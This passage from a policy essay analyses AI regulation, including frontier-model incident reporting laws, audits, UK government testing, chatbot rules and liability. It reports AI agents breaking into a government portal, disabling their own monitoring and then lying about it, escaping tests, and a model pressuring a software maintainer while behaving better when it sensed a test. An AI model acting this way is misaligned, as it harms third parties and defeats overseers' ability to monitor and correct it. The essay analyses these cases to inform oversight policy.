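They also argue that the links between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few people, but their figures support this less well. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. The fields also overlap, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both.

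Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers think of the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined this by collecting 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and having a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with its own. They sorted the papers they could read in full into four modes of engagement:

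| Mode | How researchers treat the other field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | They try to discredit it | 32 |
| Disengagement | They don't engage with its substance | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | They acknowledge it but pursue a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | They map the disagreements and look for joint work | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers, but it is less hostile than the label suggests. A paper on fairness in credit scoring counts as disengaged if it never discusses AI safety, even if it had no reason to. The scores are also approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model became substantial only after they read its explanations and revised some of their own scores.

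The 163 papers in the other three modes are better evidence about the prospects for agreement. A second language model recorded each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discussed. The papers endorsed the risk or remedy in about 71 percent of these 1,254 judgements, accepted it with conditions in 26 percent and contested it in only 1.4 percent. In each field, about three quarters of these papers also dealt with whether safety claims rest on good evidence. An ethics researcher may think benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, and a safety researcher may doubt a method for detecting lies inside a model, but both want better tests.

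The papers differed more on public oversight. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side dealt with how to give overseers knowledge and enforceable authority, for example through auditing and incident reports, compared with 1 of the 21 from the ethics side. These numbers are small, but the September coalition may have a practical problem. Its members demand independent evaluation, and few ethics researchers who work across the divide are studying how to organise it.

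Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields work on shared problems and leave open whether their communities or philosophies can or should come together. This resembles Sunstein's advice to judges, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation is sometimes better, because cooperation can weaken one side's justified demand.

### When someone has to settle the details

Events in the Senate that September show how such agreements can break down. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next day, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold described a dispute over how far the bill should go, although the senators agreed that Congress should act on AI safety.

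Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one idea under discussion, which was to let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove that they were taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm. Sunstein gave "reasonable" as an example of a word that lets legislators agree by leaving the decision to someone else. A child-safety group might think it reasonable to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, while a group worried about catastrophe might think first of testing whether it gives help with pathogens. If the secretary had staff for only one kind of test, the law would do little for one of the groups that had campaigned for it.

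Defining "advanced AI" would cause similar trouble. A compute threshold high enough to spare small companies would probably also exempt their companion chatbots, which might be the products parents fear most. Lowering the threshold to include those chatbots would also cover hundreds of developers who pose no catastrophic risk, and Greer's concern about entrenching the largest companies would become more serious.

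Groups can reduce later disputes by agreeing on something specific from the start. Two groups that support "independent evaluation" may disagree later, but they will have much less to disagree about if they have agreed on a clause that names the systems, the tests and the auditor. This is why Sunstein preferred agreements on particular results, and why the 2021 proposal warned against vague ones. Sharing a theory wouldn't prevent disputes about detail, since two people who both put preventing extinction first can still disagree about what an auditor should test.

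The reply works better for some measures than for others. The main details of a duty to report incidents are a deadline and a list of events, and each side can add events to the list with little disadvantage to the other. With binding safety standards, almost everything depends on the details. A law that requires an agency to set standards without specifying any postpones the argument until the agency writes them. By then the coalition may have moved on to other campaigns, while the companies will still have lawyers working on the question.

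A standing organisation could keep such a coalition together for longer. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than fifty member organisations and plans to coordinate their work on state, federal and international policy. The Future of Life Institute is on its steering committee. The coalition's members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the September letter, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed the June letter. Members could negotiate details before a bill appears. So far, though, their stated aim is AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", and people can share that aim while disagreeing about particular bills.

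In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at RAND also start from shared principles, and aim to turn polarised arguments about AI into work on concrete strategies. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and international security arrangements that keep rivals stable enough to build that way of living. Each, they argue, depends on the other. In a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yuan (2026) highlights the report's argument that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course.

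This diagnosis identifies an interest that rivals share despite their distrust, which may be the most they can agree on at first. Sunstein thought countries often manage to write constitutions in the same way, by adopting abstract clauses and arguing about their meaning later. Courts can usually settle those arguments, but the United States and China have no court that could do this for AI. Both governments could accept the whole RAND diagnosis and still disagree about whether to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

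## Disclosure, incident reporting, audits and government testing under both views

People who disagree about much else in AI policy often recommend the same few measures. They want developers to disclose how they manage risk, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work, and they want governments to be able to test models. Three American states and the European Union have now put some of these measures into law, so anyone can check whether they address present harms and still matter for advanced AI. The answer depends largely on how the laws define their terms. For example, a duty to report incidents does not help a teenager harmed by a chatbot unless the law counts that harm as an incident.

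### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers only models above its compute threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers that are also "large" by revenue. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of internal use.

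The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, and the law then requires it to follow that framework. A developer can therefore comply by promising little and keeping those promises.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

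- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

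New York and Illinois adopted both definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than California's in a few places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and large developers must register with the state and pay the costs of the office that administers the law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the negotiators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines.

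Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

The EU AI Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, tell the companies that build on it what the model can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

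| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU general-purpose duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
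| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Commission can evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

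All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The fines differ more than the duties do. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the three state laws set fines only for large developers that fail to report. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, so a family that thinks a company has hidden an incident can only complain and hope the state sues.

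### Four cases

Suppose the following things happen.

1. A welfare agency's software wrongly stops a disabled man's housing benefit.
2. A chatbot encourages a sixteen-year-old girl to hurt herself, and she is seriously injured.
3. An AI agent that a company is running internally breaks into a government data portal and copies non-public files.
4. A model gives a man expert-level help in designing a biological weapon, and the police arrest him before he makes it.

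The table shows how the definitions apply, assuming that the model is large enough for the law to cover it in every case except the first, where it probably isn't.

| Case | "Critical safety incident" in the three states | "Catastrophic risk" in the three states | "Serious incident" in the EU | "Systemic risk" in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit wrongly stopped | No | No | Only if a covered model was involved and the decision broke rights law | Not from one decision |
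| Teenager harmed by a chatbot | Very unlikely | No | Yes | Possibly, if many users are exposed |
| Agent breaks into a portal | No | Yes, if similar attacks could do enormous damage | Unclear | Yes, if similar attacks could do harm at scale |
| Help with a weapon, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The state laws don't help the man who lost his housing benefit. The agency's software may be a simple statistical model or a list of rules, and even if a frontier model made the decision, one lost benefit is far less harm than 50 casualties. This is by design. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. The EU's definition of a serious incident does include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal could count. But the company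 that made the model has the duty to report, and it will probably never hear about the decision. A different part of the EU Act is much more likely to help him, because it treats software that decides on public benefits as high-risk and puts duties on both its makers and its users.

The lawyer for the teenager's family might argue that a chatbot which doesn't follow its safety training is a "loss of control" that caused bodily injury. None of the three state laws defines the phrase. The argument would be ambitious, because people who write about loss of control usually mean a system that its developer can't correct or shut down, and the company could have changed the chatbot at any time. The case is much simpler under the EU's AI Act, which counts serious harm to a person's health as a serious incident if an AI system causes it directly or indirectly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice,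 which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers both mental and physical health. It gives them ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm.

SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe, so large developers must assess that danger, including from agents that only their own staff use. But if one of those agents carries out a small cyberattack, the developer doesn't have to tell the state, even though the attack is an early example of the danger it had to assess.

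European law is less clear. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which might cover the portal. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think this exemption covers the agents that escaped from tests that year. The answer could matter soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

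All four laws require developers to assess whether their models could help someone make a weapon. But in the three states, that help becomes a reportable incident only after a weapon has caused harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic, when the state would probably already know about the harm. If the man's design had failed, or the police had caught him first, the state's emergency office might never learn that the model had answered him.

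The state reporting duties therefore cover none of the four cases. The laws' sponsors were focused on catastrophe, so the omission of the benefit and teenager cases is unsurprising. Leaving out the agent and weapon cases is more surprising, because those are the early warnings that people worried about catastrophe most want. This is largely due to the late amendments to SB 53, which made several events reportable only if they caused harm. The other two states copied the result.

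A model that deceives its developer is the exception, because this can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. But much is left to the company's judgement, as a recent case shows. ABC News reported in October 2026 (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*) that two of the company's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. SB 53 requires a report only if the event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI would be the first to decide whether it did.

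### What a reporting duty would have changed in the Medicare case

The Medicare break-in of June 2026 is a real and unusually well-documented example of the third case. The first, second, fifth and seventh dates below come from the documents that Information Age compiled, and the deadlines are calculated from those dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
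| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded it | 55 |
| 15 August | A 72-hour deadline would have passed | 58 |
| 27 August | A 15-day deadline would have passed | 70 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 93 |

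The news would have come two weeks earlier under California's deadline, and nearly four weeks earlier under a 72-hour deadline. Earlier notice would have been useful because the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the hole was still there, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded it, so anyone else who found it in those weeks could have used it.

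OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. All three state laws already address this problem by letting a developer file a short first report and amend it later.

But for 55 of the 84 days, nobody at OpenAI had noticed what its agent had done. A deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened that period, and on its own it could discourage developers from looking. OpenAI found the break-in only because it went back through billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. A rule that made developers search their old records after any serious incident, or monitor internal agents as they ran, might have saved more time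 than a shorter deadline.

Another problem is who gets the report. If SB 53 had covered the break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office has more freedom to share reports with "other governmental entities". None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the owner of the computer it broke into. OpenAI's email was late, but in one respect it was more useful to Australia than a prompt report to California would have been, because it went to the agency that could fix the vulnerability.

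A reporting law works only if someone reads the reports promptly and knows whom to call. OpenAI's report was of little use for the first day and a half because the company had sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia then took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had disclosed the breach and that the prime minister had criticised OpenAI's response. He had good reason to, though the news had also taken nine days to reach his own office.

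New York nearly had a law that would have covered an incident like this. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version of the act that would have required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. OpenAI had not asked its agent to break into anything. A lawyer could still have argued about whether the Medicare case suggested that the model could cause critical harm, but the reporting requirement would not have depended on anyone being injured. The state replaced that text in March 2026, three months before the break-in.

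The Medicare agent was not an isolated case. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but under the law's definition of an incident, the first summary could accurately list none.

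### Disclosure and audits

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. This is a common argument for process rules, but the state will get evidence only on the subjects it asks about, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk. Even after ten years of these reports, a legislator could not use them to find out how often chatbots encourage teenagers to hurt themselves.

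A small part of SB 53 helps ordinary users. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a new model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way for people to contact the company. A company can meet these modest duties in the documents it already publishes with its models. The EU requires much more disclosure that is useful today. A company building benefits software on someone else's model is entitled to information about that model's limits, and artists can read a summary of what the developer trained it on. The same chapter of the EU law requires developers of the most capable models to test them for systemic risks. Disclosure under these rules serves both people concerned with present harms and those concerned with advanced AI, though the two groups use different documents.

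Disclosures also have to be true, and both California and New York forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check them, which leaves the state relying partly on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an employee who reviews conversations with distressed teenagers would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

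Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first of these laws to address the problem directly. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departure from the law's requirements, and assesses whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out those requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

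An audit of this kind checks whether a company did what it said. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will review the logs of internal agents every week. An auditor who found that nobody had opened them for two months would have to report it, which might lead someone to discover a break-in like the one in Australia. If the framework didn't promise reviews, the auditor would not have to report that the logs went unread.

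The Act also doesn't require the auditor to check whether a company reported the incidents it found, because the audit covers the section on frameworks and disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor will still look at how the company identifies incidents, since the framework has to describe that. Developers can also forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents, and may redact the copy of the report that goes to the attorney general. Some of these restrictions have good security reasons, since a report that described exactly how to get around a model's safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked.

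The Illinois audits do almost nothing about present harms, because the frameworks they check cover only catastrophic risk. The Act also requires auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety, who are not usually experts in discrimination or adolescent psychology. But another legislature could copy the rules on independence, access and publication for audits of hiring software, which they would suit just as well.

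### The UK AI Security Institute

A government that tests models itself doesn't have to depend on a company's description of them. Britain, which has one of the most experienced teams, founded the AI Safety Institute in late 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

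The narrower remit dropped one present harm but included two others. The institute has also continued to study how people use chatbots. Its survey of British adults for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

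*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to find out why this had happened. The model attacked just as often when the researchers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person, which suggests that it had not attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the model could recognise the harm and do it anyway, which is worse than failing to recognise it and harder to fix with better instructions. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

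None of the three state laws would have required a report of this incident either, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The incident also shows that testing can cause the harm it is meant to detect, so testing teams need the same containment they expect of developers.

Much of the institute's method would also work on present harms. The researchers changed one fact, kept everything else the same and counted how often the model attacked. An investigator can test benefits software the same way by submitting a claim twice, changing only the claimant's sex or nationality. That test is easier in one respect, because ordinary benefits software won't detect a test and behave better during it.

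The institute's methods are useful for examining bias in public services, but most of its present staff lack the right knowledge and most of its contacts can't provide access, which are harder problems. An expert in biological weapons doesn't know which refusals are lawful under benefits rules. The institute works with AI companies, while the relevant software and case records are inside a ministry or a local council, which may not want anyone to look. Britain would need to hire people with different expertise and give them a legal right to see the records.

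Chatbots that harm teenagers are a much better fit. They often run on models the institute already tests, from companies it already works with. Its researchers could script the messages of a lonely fifteen-year-old, simulate several weeks of conversation, and measure how often the chatbot encourages self-harm or discourages the child from talking to a parent. The existing institute could do this work, though it would need advice from clinicians.

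### How to widen the laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, or HB 4705, is a draft that already combines both aims. As introduced by Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, the bill had two kinds of reportable event. The first was a critical safety incident, as in the other state laws, but defined more broadly. It included the theft or accidental release of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and a loss of control that only showed increased catastrophic risk. The second was a child safety incident, meaning the death or bodily injury of a minor because of how a chatbot behaved. Providers with at least $25 million in revenue, whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users, would have had to report these to the attorney general within 15 days.

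Under this bill, the injury to the sixteen-year-old would probably be reportable, and the Medicare agent case might be. But the bill defines a child safety risk as one from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. A company that builds a companion chatbot on a model licensed from another company could argue that the definition doesn't apply to it, although the bill is clearly meant to regulate such providers. Deleting a few words from the definition would fix this.

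SB 315 became law with no child safety provision. Legislators did not necessarily reject the idea, because HB 4705 also contained stronger measures, including a ban on deploying models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risk. Any of these could have reduced its support.

The table gives a verdict on each measure as it now stands, with the change that would do most to widen it.

| Measure | Serves present harms? | Serves advanced-AI risk? | Most useful change |
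|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure rules | Barely | Yes, to the standard each company sets | Require assessments of risks to children and other users |
| EU disclosure rules | Yes | Yes | Say plainly when they cover models used only inside a company |
| State incident reports | No | Barely, before a catastrophe | Remove the injury condition, add serious harm to minors, and require notice to victims |
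| EU incident reports | Yes, if a covered model is involved | Partly | Add near misses |
| Illinois audits | No | Yes, from 2028 | Include incident reporting and harm to users |
| UK government testing | Fraud and child abuse, but not bias | Yes | Add chatbot harm to minors, then bias, with access to public bodies' systems |

Extending the state reporting laws to cases where an AI system gains access to someone else's computer without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt, would make a large difference. The developer would have to notify both the state and the computer's owner within 72 hours of learning of the incident. Companies already know how to do this because data breach laws commonly require them to notify the people affected. The change would have covered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face incidents, and it would help a small business whose customer records an agent had copied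 as much as it would help someone tracking loss of control.

The main objection to wider definitions is that they would produce too many reports. An office that receives thousands of reports about upsetting conversations may miss the one about a model that disabled its own monitoring. Companies that fear a fine may also report everything to protect themselves, which makes serious reports harder to find. HB 4705's separate categories are a reasonable answer, since different staff can read each kind of report. Those staff need funding, and New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their offices. Each state will therefore have a funded team, which counts under the five questions as something left behind for reuse because a later legislature could give it more duties.

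Wider definitions would still not help the man who lost his housing benefit, because the developer doesn't know about the decision, and there may be no frontier developer involved. The agency does know, or could find out by checking a sample of its refusals. To help him, a reporting duty would have to fall on the agency and cover the software on its own computers, however little computing power went into making it.

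## Chatbot safety rules, liability and limits on development under both views

Two weeks after signing California's frontier law, Governor Newsom signed another law meant to help people the frontier law does not, such as the sixteen-year-old whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt herself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that people use for company or emotional support. New York had enacted similar rules earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

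### What SB 243 requires

According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that they are talking to an AI, keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and give minors extra protection. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) explains that operators must give the AI notice only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, and that the extra protection applies only to users the operator knows are minors. The annual reports begin in July 2027. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue.

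The self-harm protocol protects users of any age, so the girl's family could sue without proving that the operator knew her age, though they would have to prove that the operator broke the law and that this led to her injury. If the operator had a proper protocol that failed that night, the family might have no claim under SB 243 and would need to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

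SB 243 places its duties on whoever operates the chatbot, including a company that builds a companion on a model licensed from someone else. Under the Illinois draft on child safety, such a company could have argued that it wasn't covered. But these operators can usually change only the chatbot's instructions and filters, and have to ask the model's developer to fix problems in the model itself.

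The legislature removed some of the bill's most informative requirements. An earlier version, described in another analysis for the California Legislature, would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and to count how often users showed signs of suicidal thinking and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. AGORA's summary of the enacted law mentions reports on crisis notifications but no audits. The number of notifications is hard to interpret because it can rise either when more users are in distress or when a filter gets better at detecting them. A count of how often the chatbot brought up suicide would give evidence of the model's own behaviour. Engineers could search the same logs for other things a model does without being asked, such as telling a user to hide a plan from the police.

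### Suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general sued OpenAI in 2026, and families have also sued the company. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can usually sue a company for deceiving consumers even if no customer has sued.

A state doesn't need an AI law to sue a company that called a chatbot safe for children after its own tests had shown otherwise. It could bring the same kind of case against a developer of advanced AI that, for example, assured customers its agents could not leave a test environment when its own staff had seen them do it. A case about the risk of catastrophe in general would be much weaker. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that the technology could end in disaster, so it would be hard to accuse their companies of hiding that danger.

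The lawsuits may be more useful for the documents they uncover. States can demand internal messages and test results, which could reveal who decided to release a model and what they knew. People studying loss of control would want the same information, although a court may seal much of it.

A legislature might want a chatbot law that would still be useful if AI became far more capable. The table covers the provisions already in SB 243 and two the legislature could add, a general duty of care and testing before release. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

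| Part of the rules | Use for the injured teenager | Use for more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Covers foreseeable self-harm | Could cover break-ins and weapons, if the law doesn't limit it to chatbots |
| Records | Show what the chatbot did and what the company knew | Could show misuse early; agents without users need their own logs |
| Testing before release | Could find the problem before she used the product | Same legal access, with different experts |
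| Age checks | Trigger the extra protections for minors | Very little |
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Slight | Very little |

Age checks are irrelevant to an agent that has no user, and they would not stop most people seeking biological weapons, who are probably adults. A company could, however, use identity checks to decide who may ask detailed questions about pathogens. A notice that the user is talking to an AI works only while the operator controls the system, so an AI that had escaped its developer and was impersonating a bank official would not display one.

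SB 243's protocol is a duty of care limited to suicide and self-harm. By the five questions, the law does well if AI progress is slow, because courts can enforce it now and the harm is real. It is worth much less if progress is fast. It can do some harm in either case, because a thief or an abusive parent might want the records an operator keeps of distressed teenagers' conversations. It leaves behind some records and practice in handling dangerous conversations, though less than it would if it required audits.

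If the attorneys general win or settle, they could ask for any of the five parts in the table. Age checks would be valuable to parents but would do very little about more capable AI. A settlement that also required testing over long conversations, with records a state could inspect, would help other children like the girl and give a regulator more to build on.

### How liability works, and where it stops

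A right to sue changes what companies do even when nobody sues. Suppose a filter costs $2 million and would prevent injuries that would otherwise cost the developer $5 million in damages. A developer that expects to pay those damages will install the filter without a regulator having to require it or work out which filter is best.

The strength of this incentive depends on when the developer has to pay. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm even if it was careful. This gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, but also makes some useful products too expensive to offer.

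Under both rules, the incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay. The table shows a hypothetical uninsured firm worth $10 billion that must pay for all the harm it causes until its money runs out.

| Harm if it happens | Chance | Expected harm | Most the firm expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
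| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |

The firm bears the whole expected cost in the first two rows but only a hundredth of it in the last, because it can't lose more than the $10 billion it has. A $1 trillion disaster therefore costs the firm no more than a $10 billion one, and everyone else bears the remaining $990 billion.

Suppose a $200 million precaution would halve the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, 25 times its cost, but it would reduce the firm's expected payment by only $50 million, so the firm would lose $150 million by taking it. The firm would have even less incentive to make the disaster smaller. Better containment that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would reduce the expected harm by $9 billion but save the firm nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

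Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. Executives care about more than money, and presumably want to survive, but a competitor that ignores the risk can sell its product for less, so these motives are an unreliable substitute for the missing $990 billion. The problem is worst with small firms. In this example, a company worth $1 trillion would have the full incentive, while a start-up with the same dangerous model might have almost none.

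Compulsory insurance would help a little. With $50 billion of cover, the firm and its insurer together would expect to pay $600 million, which is still only 6 percent of the expected harm. But the insurer would have a good reason to inspect the firm's safeguards.

Courts could also award extra damages for near misses, small incidents that might have been large ones. If there were 100 near misses for every trillion-dollar disaster, adding $9.9 billion to the damages for each near miss would recover the $990 billion that the firm could not pay after a disaster. But a single near miss would then take nearly everything the firm owned, and no judge could know whether the ratio was 10, 100 or 10,000.

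Without a surcharge like this, liability is of little use in the cases that worry people about advanced AI. The girl's case suits it well because she has a serious injury, a likely cause and a defendant that can pay. The man who lost his housing benefit has a claim too small to interest most lawyers, and it would probably be against the agency. Liability also tends to miss early warnings, as the state reporting laws do. The agent that broke into the government portal did little financial damage, so a court might award very little. Police arrested the man with the weapon design before he hurt anyone, so there is no harm to compensate.

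### Checking models before release

If a firm could never pay for the damage from a disaster, the government can try to keep the dangerous model from being released. Members of Congress had proposed this well before the events of 2026. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria, under a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. By mid-September 2026, Senator John Kennedy had also proposed a "kill switch" bill and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a ban on superintelligence, but there was no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

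Members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

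| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Model must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
| Evaluators | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
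| Limits on capability growth | No direct limit | No direct limit | Government can impose limits |

The three would apply differently to the Medicare agent. OpenAI was running it internally, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before internal use. That design is better for people worried about loss of control, and would have been better for the Australian agency whose server the agent broke into.

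Who does the evaluating also matters. Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and says the law should require them everywhere. Private organisations can pay more than the government and expand quickly, but if developers choose their own evaluators, those evaluators have a reason to keep them happy. A careful law would have to prevent this. Government evaluators are harder to hire, but the government keeps their experience and could later ask some of them to examine software used in hospitals or benefit offices.

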